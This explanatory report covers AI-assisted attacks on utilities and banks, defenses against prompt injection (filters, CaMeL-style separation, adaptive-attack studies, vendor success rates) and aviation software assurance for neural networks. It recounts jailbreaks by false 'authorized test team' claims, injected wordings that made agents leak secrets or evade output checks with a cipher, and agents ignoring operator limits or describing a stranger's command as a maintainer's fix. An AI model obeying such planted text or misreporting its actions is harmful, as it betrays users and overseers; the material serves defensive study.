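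The models mostly used default passwords and the equipment's normal commands. Local safeguards had some effect. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and a setting on a motor blocked a remote start. The laboratory copy had no staff trying to keep the plant running, so the result shows what the models can do technically but not how often an attack on a working plant would succeed.

The security company Frenos only tested whether AI models could plan infrastructure attacks, not whether they could carry them out. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5 to 92.9% of attempts. Frenos had given the models information about the targets, and some plans skipped essential steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have.

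On August 19, 2026, CISA, the FBI and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI-written scripts against Siemens industrial controllers connected to the internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* reports that the agencies thought the attackers were probably gathering information for later attacks.

In the six months to October 2026, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these incidents to AI, according to Help Net Security. AI may still have played a part, because a small utility may never find out whether a person or a model wrote the script used against it. The public evidence supports a narrower concern, that AI helps attackers exploit known weaknesses faster.

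### Two criminal campaigns

On October 21, 2026, the security startup Straiker reported that a group called CyberCartel had used AI agents against more than 400 financial institutions in Latin America. Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* states in its headline that the group stole passwords and other details from all of them. Business Today explains that 400 is the number of targets, not the number of successful break-ins.

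Straiker has not named the institutions or said how many were breached. Its main evidence is a database of 4,493 records, including 2,911 email addresses and 903 account numbers. DonanımHaber's *Hackerlar yapay zekayı kullanarak yüzlerce bankayı hedef aldı* reports that The Information, the news site that broke the story, saw records stolen from one institution. Nobody has published a figure for stolen money, and Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026) says the scale of the damage still needs independent confirmation.

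The group reportedly divided the work among several models. According to SBS News' *AI 에이전트, 중남미 금융사 400곳 자동 해킹*, xAI's Grok collected information about targets, four Claude agents chose methods of attack, and another Claude model coordinated them. The attackers told the models that they were an authorized test team. If Claude still refused, the system tried Kimi, a Chinese model. If Kimi refused too, the system ran attack code the group had already written.

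Anthropic revoked the stolen credential the group was using. The attack shows what thieves can do with keys taken from AI services. An attacker used the same cover story in another AI-assisted campaign, described by Trend Micro. The model often refused when the attacker named a government target but complied after repeated attempts.

The evidence is much better for the second campaign, which targeted PaperCut, a program that schools and businesses use to manage printing. GreyNoise, a company that runs sensors to observe attackers, tracked the attacker's server and counted at least 440 compromised installations at 395 identified organizations. Blackpoint Cyber separately traced the campaign in *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, using files that the attacker had left exposed.

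| | Bank campaign | PaperCut campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | More than 400 institutions | At least 1,005 addresses on an early list |
| Known break-ins | No published count | At least 440 installations |
| Full control of an organization's network accounts | Unknown | 12 organizations |
| Evidence | Straiker's report, plus records from one institution seen by a news site | Observations by two security companies |

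PaperCut published its security advisory on August 27. Four days later, the attacker's AI agents compared the repaired software with the old version to find the flaws, and broke into a real target just under four hours after starting. Once the full campaign began, they got into 11 organizations in 26 seconds, and an organization that took a week to install the update was too late to protect itself.

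Breaking into a print server did not usually give the attacker control of an organization's other systems. By the time GreyNoise stopped observing, the attacker had gained full control at only 12 of the 395 organizations (3%), partly because they had not yet followed up on many of the break-ins. A Cloudflare firewall stopped at least one attack. The victims included 13 installations in a category that covers manufacturing, energy and utilities. GreyNoise recorded no case of full control at these installations and reported no effect on industrial equipment.

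The attacker also had trouble controlling the agents. The agents were supposed to avoid 28 countries, including China, Brazil and South Africa, but GreyNoise counted 20 compromised installations in eight of those countries. The agents ran on OpenAI's Codex software with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so refusals trained into OpenAI's models would not have stopped them.

### AI inside the control room

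Utilities can also create danger themselves by letting AI influence how a plant runs. CISA and Australia's ACSC addressed this risk in guidance dated December 3, 2025, which they wrote with seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Europe and New Zealand. The guidance is voluntary, unlike the security rules for large power grids.

The agencies recommend first checking whether an established tool would do the job. They say LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because LLMs can produce plausible but false information. Other AI systems may respond too slowly for a process that needs correcting at once, or become less accurate as the plant changes.

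CISA and its partners see more use for AI that predicts when a machine will need repair. They see LLMs mainly as office tools that work on data exported from the plant. The plant should send that data out without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. A hijacked LLM could then mislead an engineer but couldn't operate a pump itself.

Even a system that only gives warnings can cause trouble. Suppose an AI checks each of 50 pumps once a minute and wrongly reports a fault in 0.1% of checks. That makes

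50 × 1,440 × 0.001 = 72 false alarms a day.

If a real fault occurs once a month, operators will see more than 2,000 false alarms for each real fault and may well start ignoring the alarms. An accuracy figure alone can hide this problem, so the agencies tell operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults.

The guidance states that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning that people remain responsible for preventing injury when AI is used. It advises against letting AI control equipment without a person involved, and warns that problems can grow before operators notice them. Asking for approval is not enough if people approve without reading, as Gemini's users might. The agencies also recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses, which gives them a basis for rejecting it.

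A plant needs a way to run without the AI. The guidance calls for a fallback to conventional automation or manual control, with set limits for when to switch, and for emergency plans that explain how to bypass a failed AI system. Buyers should ask whether a product works without an internet connection and whether they can turn off its AI features. Staff who rely on AI may forget how to run the equipment by hand, so a utility has to keep them practicing even while the AI is working well.

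## Filters and separation: two ways to stop hijacked assistants

A water plant can keep a language model away from its pumps, but an email assistant needs access to email to be useful, so its developers need another way to stop a stranger's text from controlling it. Database programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which keep the command separate from whatever a visitor types, but language models have no equivalent.

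In his December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model will probably always carry some risk. If that risk is too high even after developers have limited what the model can do, the model may be unsuitable for the task.

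He also fears a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused, as companies add language models to most kinds of software. Security researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Developers adopted better habits after a decade of break-ins.

Developers have tried two main approaches. One is to train models and filter their input so that attacks succeed less often. The other is to separate the parts of an assistant, so that a stranger's text can't trigger a harmful action even when it fools the model.

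### Training and filtering

Developers train a model to resist injection by giving it examples of planted instructions and rewarding it for sticking to the user's request. They can also put markers around outside text, repeat the user's request after it, or add a filter like the classifiers in Copilot and Gemini. These methods appeal to companies because the assistant can still do nearly everything it could before.

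They all depend on recognizing an attack, and some attacks will get past. The risk then depends on how often an attacker can try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a filter misses 1% of attacks, someone who tries 100 times will get through with a probability of

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

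A filter ten times better, which misses only 0.1% of attacks, cuts this chance to about 10%. But an attacker can bring it back up to 63% by making 1,000 attempts, and emails cost almost nothing to send.

Real attempts aren't independent. The security company Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, with a set of strong attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had a 4.7% chance of success, the formula would predict 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. Some test scenarios probably resisted almost every attempt while others failed quickly, so persistence helped less than the formula suggests. However, the formula also assumes that attackers learn nothing from their failures.

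### Attackers who adapt to the defense

Researchers who invent a defense often test it on a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) took 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection and let attackers adapt to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its programs wrote an attack, tried it, scored the result and used the score to write a better one. The team also held a competition in which more than 500 people looked for attacks by hand.

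The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The table shows results for some of the prompt injection defenses.

| Defense | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Above 95% |
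| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice, once without the user's request, and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

The researchers tested the first three on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security tests in which an agent works with simulated email, bank accounts and similar services. The benchmark's own fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1 or 2%.

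People did better than the programs. In a selected group of tests that both attempted, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors together broke every defense.

The attackers had plenty of computing power and could see how confident a filter was that their text was malicious, advantages that a criminal may lack. Nasr and colleagues allowed this because they wanted to know whether anyone could break the defenses, not how much work it would take. The results therefore show that these defenses offer no guarantee, but not how often criminals will get through. The researchers still recommend filters as one part of a defense because filters block unsophisticated attacks.

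In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacking program had much less information. It learned only whether each attack had worked, which a thief could learn by planting false payment details and watching for the money. The PIGuard filter had blocked every fixed attack on an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the program's new attacks succeeded. This is well below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues achieved against the same filter, though the two tests differed in other ways too.

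Training on more attacks doesn't always help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that agents became easier to hijack after training on a larger collection of injections. Thousands of examples may be the same attack in slightly different words, so they teach a model little about other attacks.

### The rates that developers report

AI companies publish their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The table gives some rates from Anthropic's cards, as reported by VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. It also includes results from Gray Swan's public tracker, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

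| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| The same | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| The same, with extra safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 1 | 7.03% | VentureBeat |
| The same, with extra safeguards | 1 | 2.09% | VentureBeat |
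| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 94.3% | iAfrica |

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack while coding but not while controlling a screen, so no single rate describes how well a model resists attacks. Comparing results from different tests can also mislead. The newer Opus 4.8 resisted attacks less well than Opus 4.6 while coding, perhaps only because the testers used stronger attacks.

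The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% is better evidence of progress, because both figures come from the same kind of test with the same number of attempts. Anthropic also reports that, in its agent safety tests, Opus 5 improved most at resisting prompt injection.

Opus 5 had a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. This is an impressive result, but it doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If attacks worked in 2.3% of such scenarios, a test of 129 would still find none about 5% of the time, because

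(1 − 0.023)¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05.

Attackers hijacked Opus 4.8 in a browser about 31% of the time before safeguards took effect, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder describes Opus 5's resistance as applying "in its own software", which suggests that Opus 5's rate of zero includes the effect of Anthropic's safeguards. If so, the drop from 31% to zero reflects those safeguards as well as the improvement in the model.

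Cross (2026) writes in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its GPT-6 Sol model withstood 97.13% of indirect injections and 99.99% of direct ones. The indirect figure matters more for an agent that reads strangers' text. If every attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within 24 attempts.

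Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, which makes them a useful check on the companies' figures. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the tracker's 17 tests, yet its model did worst on prompt injection. Open-weight models generally did badly. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A company that hosts an open-weight model itself may have to supply more of the protection against injection.

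### A planner, a reader and labels

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich took the second approach in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (March 2025). David C counts the paper among the first major publications on designing systems to withstand prompt injection. The researchers assumed that planted text will sometimes fool a model, so their system, CaMeL, divides the assistant's work between two models and ordinary software.

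The planner is a language model that receives the user's request but no outside text. It writes a short program that lists which tools to use and in what order. The reader is a second model that processes emails, web pages and files. It can extract a date or write a summary, but it can't use any tools, and its answers don't go back to the planner.

The ordinary software runs the program. It labels each piece of data with its source and passes the label on to anything made from that data. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a set of rules.

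Suppose a user writes, "Send Ana the report she asked for in her last email." Ana's email quotes a message from a supplier, in which an attacker has planted instructions to send the company's payroll file to an outside address.

1. The planner receives the user's sentence but not the email. It writes a program that looks up Ana's address in the user's contacts, fetches her last email, has the reader find the name of the report, and sends that file to Ana.
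2. The software fetches the email and labels its contents as untrusted.
3. The planted text fools the reader, which returns the name of the payroll file instead of the report. The reader can't send the file. The file name keeps the email's "untrusted" label.
4. Before sending anything, the software checks the recipient and the file. The address came from the user's contacts, so it passes. Because the file name came from untrusted text, the rules let the file go only to someone who already has access to it. Ana doesn't have access to the payroll, so the software blocks the email or asks the user.

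The planner had set Ana as the recipient before any model read the email, so the attacker's address could not replace hers. The result would have been the same even if a filter had missed the planted text.

The protection depends on the rules. If Ana had access to the payroll, she would receive the wrong file. If the user had asked to send the report to an address given in the email, the address would also come from untrusted text. The software would then have to interrupt the user or refuse a request that is usually harmless.

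CaMeL also can't ensure that a summary is true. If the user only wants to know what an email says, the attacker can try to make the model reading it falsely report that a meeting has moved or that a supplier has a new bank account. The software can warn that the summary came from outside text, but it can't check the facts. Someone who believes the summary may then send a payment to that account themselves.

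### Two simple versions that stopped every leak

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested simpler forms of separation. They gave an agent a fake password-like secret, told it to keep the secret private, and asked it to summarize a web page. Each page contained instructions to send the secret to an outside server.

When the instructions were blunt, GPT-4o never leaked the secret. The researchers then reworded the request as a routine technical step, and GPT-4o leaked in 40% of trials overall and in every trial with two of the wordings. For one type of wording, they calculated that an attacker who tried three versions would succeed about 96% of the time. Removing the order to keep the secret private made little difference. This suggests that the model was treating the request as part of its task rather than overcoming any reluctance to leak.

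Two defenses cut the leaks to zero. The first blocked the agent from sending anything to a server that wasn't on a closed list. The second gave the secret only to a planner and the page only to a reader, as in CaMeL but without its full system of labels. The agent still produced a useful summary in nine of ten ordinary runs.

Rahman and Kim acknowledge that these zeros follow largely from the design, since a reader can't reveal a secret it doesn't have, whatever instructions the page contains. They also mention one slip in 100 on the planner's side, which the design doesn't rule out.

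A closed list protects data only if every destination on it is safe. EchoLeak got past one that included a Teams service that would fetch any address. The list also has to be short to be useful, so it suits an agent that posts to one company system better than one that writes to new customers.

The defenses that depended on recognizing an attack or a leak did less well. A model trained to resist injection leaked the secret in 32.5% of trials. A check that searched outgoing messages for the secret missed it whenever the model encoded it with a simple letter-substitution cipher that the researchers hadn't prepared the check for.

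Filtering did succeed once, when the researchers asked a separate model only to decide whether each page contained instructions to leak a secret. It caught all 80 malicious pages and flagged no clean ones. But they had told it what kind of attack to look for, and a filter facing an unfamiliar attack would probably do worse.

The study used older models and let each agent take only one action. An agent that takes many steps might leak a secret in pieces or try another route after a check blocks its first attempt.

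### Attacks that corrupt data instead of giving orders

Separating instructions from data doesn't help if the attacker only needs to corrupt the data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which the agent does what the user asked but relies on false information.

An email program gives the model a structured record, with the sender's address in one field and the message in another. An attacker can write a message that imitates the start of a second record listing a trusted colleague as the sender. The email program treats the whole text as the attacker's message, but the model may mistake it for two emails.

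This attack is harder to prevent than SQL injection. To fool a database, an attacker has to reproduce its punctuation exactly, so programmers can defend it by neutralizing a few special characters. Choi and colleagues found that inexact punctuation could fool a model. Several substitutes, including some quite unlike the real characters, worked on GPT-5.2 between 36 and 43% of the time. Removing all such characters stopped most attacks but also damaged ordinary web addresses and file names.

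The attacks worked on commercial products. In a test on a shopping page, a fake product review made browser agents mistake the "Buy Now" button for a link to more text. Claude in Chrome asked the user for permission to click but didn't identify the button. Coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mistook a stranger's comment for advice from a project's maintainer, and could then run a harmful command. They also asked for approval, but described the command as the maintainer's fix. All three companies have acknowledged the reports.

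The researchers added 108 attacks of this kind to AgentDojo and tested several defenses on an agent that used GPT-5.2. One filter, Llama Prompt Guard 2, detected about a third of the benchmark's ordinary injections but none of the new attacks. The table shows how much some of the other defenses improved security and reduced usefulness.

| Defense | Corrupted-data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
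|---|---|---|
| Only the training already in GPT-5.2 | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes added to the names of data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which limits tool calls with rules | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |

CaMeL achieved a perfect score, but the agent using it completed only about 35 of the 96 ordinary tasks, compared with 83 without the defense.

CaMeL's security depended on the labels. With only the planner and reader, 25% of the attacks still succeeded, because the reader extracted false values and the planner's program used them. CaMeL's normal mode does use labels, but 23.1% of attacks got past it. A design can guarantee security only if the code implements it correctly, and the researchers traced these failures to a programming mistake that removed the "untrusted" label when the reader extracted a value.

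Strict mode also tracks indirect influence. Suppose a program sends a report only if an email is urgent. A stranger who writes that email can affect whether the report goes out, even if none of their text appears in the outgoing message. Strict mode therefore labels the result as untrusted, which closes a way around the rules but blocks more legitimate work.

Only 0.2% of the benchmark's ordinary injections succeeded against GPT-5.2 without any added defense. But these injections were a fixed set, and Nasr and colleagues showed that this kind of test is misleading, so the low rate is not good evidence that filters and training work well.

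### Usefulness and guarantees

The case for training and filtering is that the assistant remains useful and gets harder to attack over time. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in a browser against an adaptive attacker who had 100 attempts in each environment. 8% of attacks succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards, which still let users browse. A filter can also be added to an existing product without a redesign, and it may stop most of the crude attacks that people actually send.

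Separation has the advantage that it doesn't have to recognize the attack. A better-worded email can't change a recipient that the planner has already chosen. Developers who rely on a filter have to keep up with every new wording, and attackers may find one first. Separation instead requires developers to write rules that cover the important actions and make sure the code enforces them, which is difficult for a general assistant but manageable for one that does a few known jobs.

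Separation works best when the user's request contains enough information to plan the whole task. Given a request like "Do whatever Ana's email asks", the planner can't write the program without knowing what the email says. This limitation probably explains much of the gap between the 90% that Rahman and Kim measured on a simple summary and the 36.5% that Choi and colleagues found.

In their survey of prompt injection, Wang and colleagues argue that most benchmarks hide this problem because their tasks specify everything in advance. They tested eight defenses on tasks where the agent has to act on what it reads, and none was secure, useful and fast at once. Some of the defenses that control an agent's actions needed up to three times as much computation, and some refused difficult tasks.

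These open-ended requests are also the hardest for filters to handle. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user let the content determine what the agent should do. If the user has asked the agent to follow an email's instructions, a planted instruction looks like part of the task. Neither filters nor separation currently handles such requests well, and people often make them when they delegate work to an assistant.

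The choice between filters and separation depends on how much harm one successful attack can do. If a company's assistants read a million malicious emails in a year and 0.1% succeed, that is 1,000 successful attacks. The company could probably tolerate 1,000 badly sorted messages, but not 1,000 payments to thieves. It makes sense to use strict separation for payments, passwords and messages to new recipients, and to rely on training and filters where a mistake is easy to undo.

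### What current products combine

Large assistants already mix the two approaches, though they lean toward training and filtering. Google supplements Gemini's classifiers and confirmations with rules about which tools the assistant can use one after another, a limited form of separation. Anthropic adds safeguards and confirmations to the training of its browser agent.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser gives the items on a web page random identifiers, so an attacker can't easily make the model mistake one button for another. Choi and colleagues' attack on web pages failed against Atlas for this reason. The defense adds little overhead and doesn't require the model to recognize an attack, but it only works on structured data and only while the identifiers are hard to guess.

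A finished product can be safer than the model inside it. Rahman and Kim tried some of their attacks on ChatGPT, and the attacks failed in all 48 valid trials, although the same kinds of wording had worked on GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. They couldn't tell whether the protection came from a filter, different instructions, a different model or something else. With 48 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%.

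David C recommends that companies also log what their assistants read and do, and investigate failed tool calls. An attacker will probably need several tries to get an attack right, and the failed attempts can alert the company. These checks won't catch someone who practices on their own account first, as the researchers who hijacked Gemini did.

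## Aircraft software and AI: how much assurance testing can give

Companies that sell AI assistants mostly support their security claims with test results, such as the share of attacks that failed. Aircraft manufacturers also test their software heavily, but regulators don't accept test results alone. Some failures must be so rare that no practical amount of testing could confirm they are rare enough, so manufacturers must also show how they specified, wrote and checked the software.

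They usually do this by following DO-178C, a 2011 standard for airborne software that regulators in the US and Europe recognize. Large neural networks can't meet several of its central requirements.

### Levels A to E

DO-178C sets five levels of strictness, based on the worst result of a failure. According to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, engineers choose the level through a safety assessment of the whole system before they apply the standard.

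| Level | Worst result of a failure | Objectives to meet | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor, such as a small inconvenience | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

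An independent check is one done by someone other than the author of the work, as Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tells manufacturers in *AC 20-115D* (2017) to satisfy every objective for the assigned level and document that they have done so.

The safety assessment can be wrong. Boeing had not rated a false activation of the 737 MAX's MCAS software as catastrophic before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In both crashes, the software followed its requirements when it repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor.

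### Tracing each requirement to code and tests

A simplified requirement might be to warn the pilots if the landing gear is up and either the aircraft is below 500 feet or the flaps are set for landing. Engineers record which lines of code carry out this requirement and which tests check it. They also trace the code back to the requirements. They must explain or remove any code that matches no requirement, so anyone hiding a backdoor would have to disguise it as part of a real function.

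Engineers then measure how thoroughly the tests exercised the code. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds a rule called modified condition/decision coverage, under which the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The landing gear warning has three conditions and therefore eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

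| Test | Gear up? | Below 500 feet? | Flaps set for landing? | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Warning |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No warning |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No warning |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Warning |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the gear, tests 1 and 3 only in the altitude, and tests 3 and 4 only in the flaps. The result changes within each pair. If a programmer had forgotten the flaps, the program would still pass tests 1 and 2, which are enough to meet level B's rule about decisions, but it would fail test 4.

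Even full coverage can't reveal a requirement that nobody wrote. If the warning should also sound in a fourth situation, all four tests would pass even if the software didn't sound it then.

### Why testing can't confirm one failure in a billion hours

For large passenger aircraft, the target is no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. This target applies to the combined hardware and software of a whole function, such as moving the control surfaces. Engineers can use experience with similar parts to estimate how often hardware will break, but DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, provides no equivalent method. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that the available prediction methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

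The obvious alternative is to run the software and count the failures. If a program fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing n tests in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if a program passes n tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

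Showing that a program fails no more than once in 1,000 uses takes 3,000 tests without a failure. Showing that it fails no more than once in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years. A single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours. If engineers then fixed the fault, they would have a new program and, strictly speaking, would have to start testing again.

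In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined ways around this problem and found none that worked (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). One was to extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer during debugging, but this still required far too much testing. Another was to have separate teams write the same program and run the versions side by side. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours, and their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But confirming that independence would take as much testing as before. The failures may also not be independent, because programmers tend to struggle with the same parts of a problem. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together much more often than they would have if their failures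 had been independent.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the problem from the other side, by asking what a successful test says about the future. Someone who begins with no idea how reliable a program is, and then sees it run for t hours without failing, should put its chance of running for another s hours at

t ÷ (t + s).

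After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, it has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one, and about a 0.1% chance of running another million. Evidence of good engineering can justify more confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining all the available kinds of evidence would not establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

Regulators who approve level A software therefore trust that careful methods leave very few dangerous faults. Airliners' safety record supports that trust, but nobody has measured the reliability of a new program to a level close to the target.

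### When an attacker chooses the input

The rule of three assumes that the tests resemble the situations the software will meet in use. This is reasonable for weather and worn parts, but an attacker will look for cases that the testers missed.

A program can be extremely reliable and still be insecure. If a flaw appears for only one input in a trillion, three billion random tests would have about a 0.3% chance of finding it, and ordinary users would almost never encounter it. But an attacker who worked out the right input could trigger it every time.

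The same problem affects tests of AI models. A perfect score is evidence of a low failure rate only for attacks like the ones in the test. Most of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues examined had done well against fixed attacks but failed against attackers who adapted.

Mathematical proof can give more assurance than testing, because a proof that a program never sends a certain command covers every input, including those an attacker would choose. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends this kind of proof for life-critical systems but warns that it is only practical if designers keep the system simple. A program that checks whether a number is below a limit is simple enough, but a model with billions of weights is too complex, at least for proving anything as broad as "never follows a stranger's instructions".

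### What a large neural network lacks

Developers use neural networks mainly for tasks that they can't specify completely. Nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, or which replies to an email are helpful. Developers collect examples instead, but the examples don't cover every case. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that it may be hard to describe such a system's behavior fully through requirements.

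Without a full specification, engineers have much less to trace. They can trace the program that runs the network, but that program mostly performs the same multiplications and additions for every input. Testing with a single picture might run nearly every line and come close to satisfying the coverage rule, but show almost nothing about how the network handles other pictures. The network's behavior comes from its weights, and no individual weight corresponds to a requirement. This also makes a backdoor in a model very hard to find, because it doesn't show up as a piece of code without a purpose.

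Engineers who find a fault in ordinary software can often change a few lines of code, see which other functions use those lines and test those functions again. A neural network has no such lines, so engineers retrain it on new examples. Retraining adjusts weights that the network also uses for other tasks, and nobody can list in advance which of its other answers will change.

These problems arise because engineers can't work out from a network's weights what it will do in all the situations it may meet, even though they can inspect every weight. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, a page about the European group writing a standard for AI in aviation, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". That is misleading for a network that has finished training, since engineers can set it up to give the same output for the same input every time.

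### How aviation regulators handle machine learning

Regulators are starting with less critical uses of machine learning in aircraft. In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA said it would initially accept machine learning only in components below the two highest assurance levels, which are A and B for aircraft. Networks trained on unlabeled data can go no higher than level D. Manufacturers can sometimes justify a lower level for one component by backing it up with another, but EASA ruled out such reductions for items inside the machine-learning part of a system. It plans to revisit these limits as it gains experience.

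The concept paper also groups AI applications into three levels by how much authority they have. At level 1, the AI helps a person who makes the decisions and carries them out. At level 2, it can act by itself, but the person oversees it and can override it. At level 3, it has full authority, with a person monitoring from a distance or not involved at all. These levels are separate from DO-178C's, so a system that only advises a pilot could still be highly critical if bad advice could cause a crash.

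EASA replaces the usual tracing with "learning assurance", which is evidence that the training data were correct and representative and that the network also works on data it wasn't trained on. The manufacturer must define the conditions in which the system may operate. For a camera that helps pilots land, these might include daylight, a minimum visibility and certain kinds of runway. The narrower the conditions, the easier it is to collect enough data to cover them.

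Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into evidence about the network. For example, if the assumptions include a minimum visibility, engineers still have to decide how many hazy pictures the training data need and how hazy those pictures should be.

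Binding rules and technical standards are taking longer:

- In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to bring the framework into the rules for each area of aviation.
- In June 2026, EASA published a proposed new version of its concept paper that adds reinforcement learning and level 3 applications. It took comments until August 12.
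- EUROCAE and the US engineering body SAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for aircraft systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target of June 2026. By October 2026, EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of December 31.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety also recommends starting with lower-risk uses. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. Evidence about a fixed network remains valid as long as its operating conditions don't change, but a network that keeps learning may soon differ from the one the regulator approved.

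EASA's 2024 guidance covers neural networks trained for particular tasks. It leaves large language models for later, so it is not approval for using them to fly airliners.

### Runtime monitors and simpler backups

EASA accepts that engineers may never understand a network well enough to remove all the risk. For the remaining risk, it suggests a monitor that checks the network's output during operation, and shuts off the AI function and switches to a conventional backup if something looks wrong.

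Consider a network that uses a camera to estimate how far an aircraft is from the center of the runway during landing:

1. The monitor checks that the system is within its permitted conditions, such as daylight and good visibility.
2. It compares the network's estimate with one from a conventional radio landing aid.
3. If the two differ by more than a fixed limit, the monitor disconnects the network.
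4. The aircraft continues on the radio aid alone, or the pilots abandon the landing and go around.

This arrangement can make the testing problem more manageable. Suppose the network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one such error in 100,000. The chance that a dangerous error gets through in any hour is then

1/10,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in a billion.

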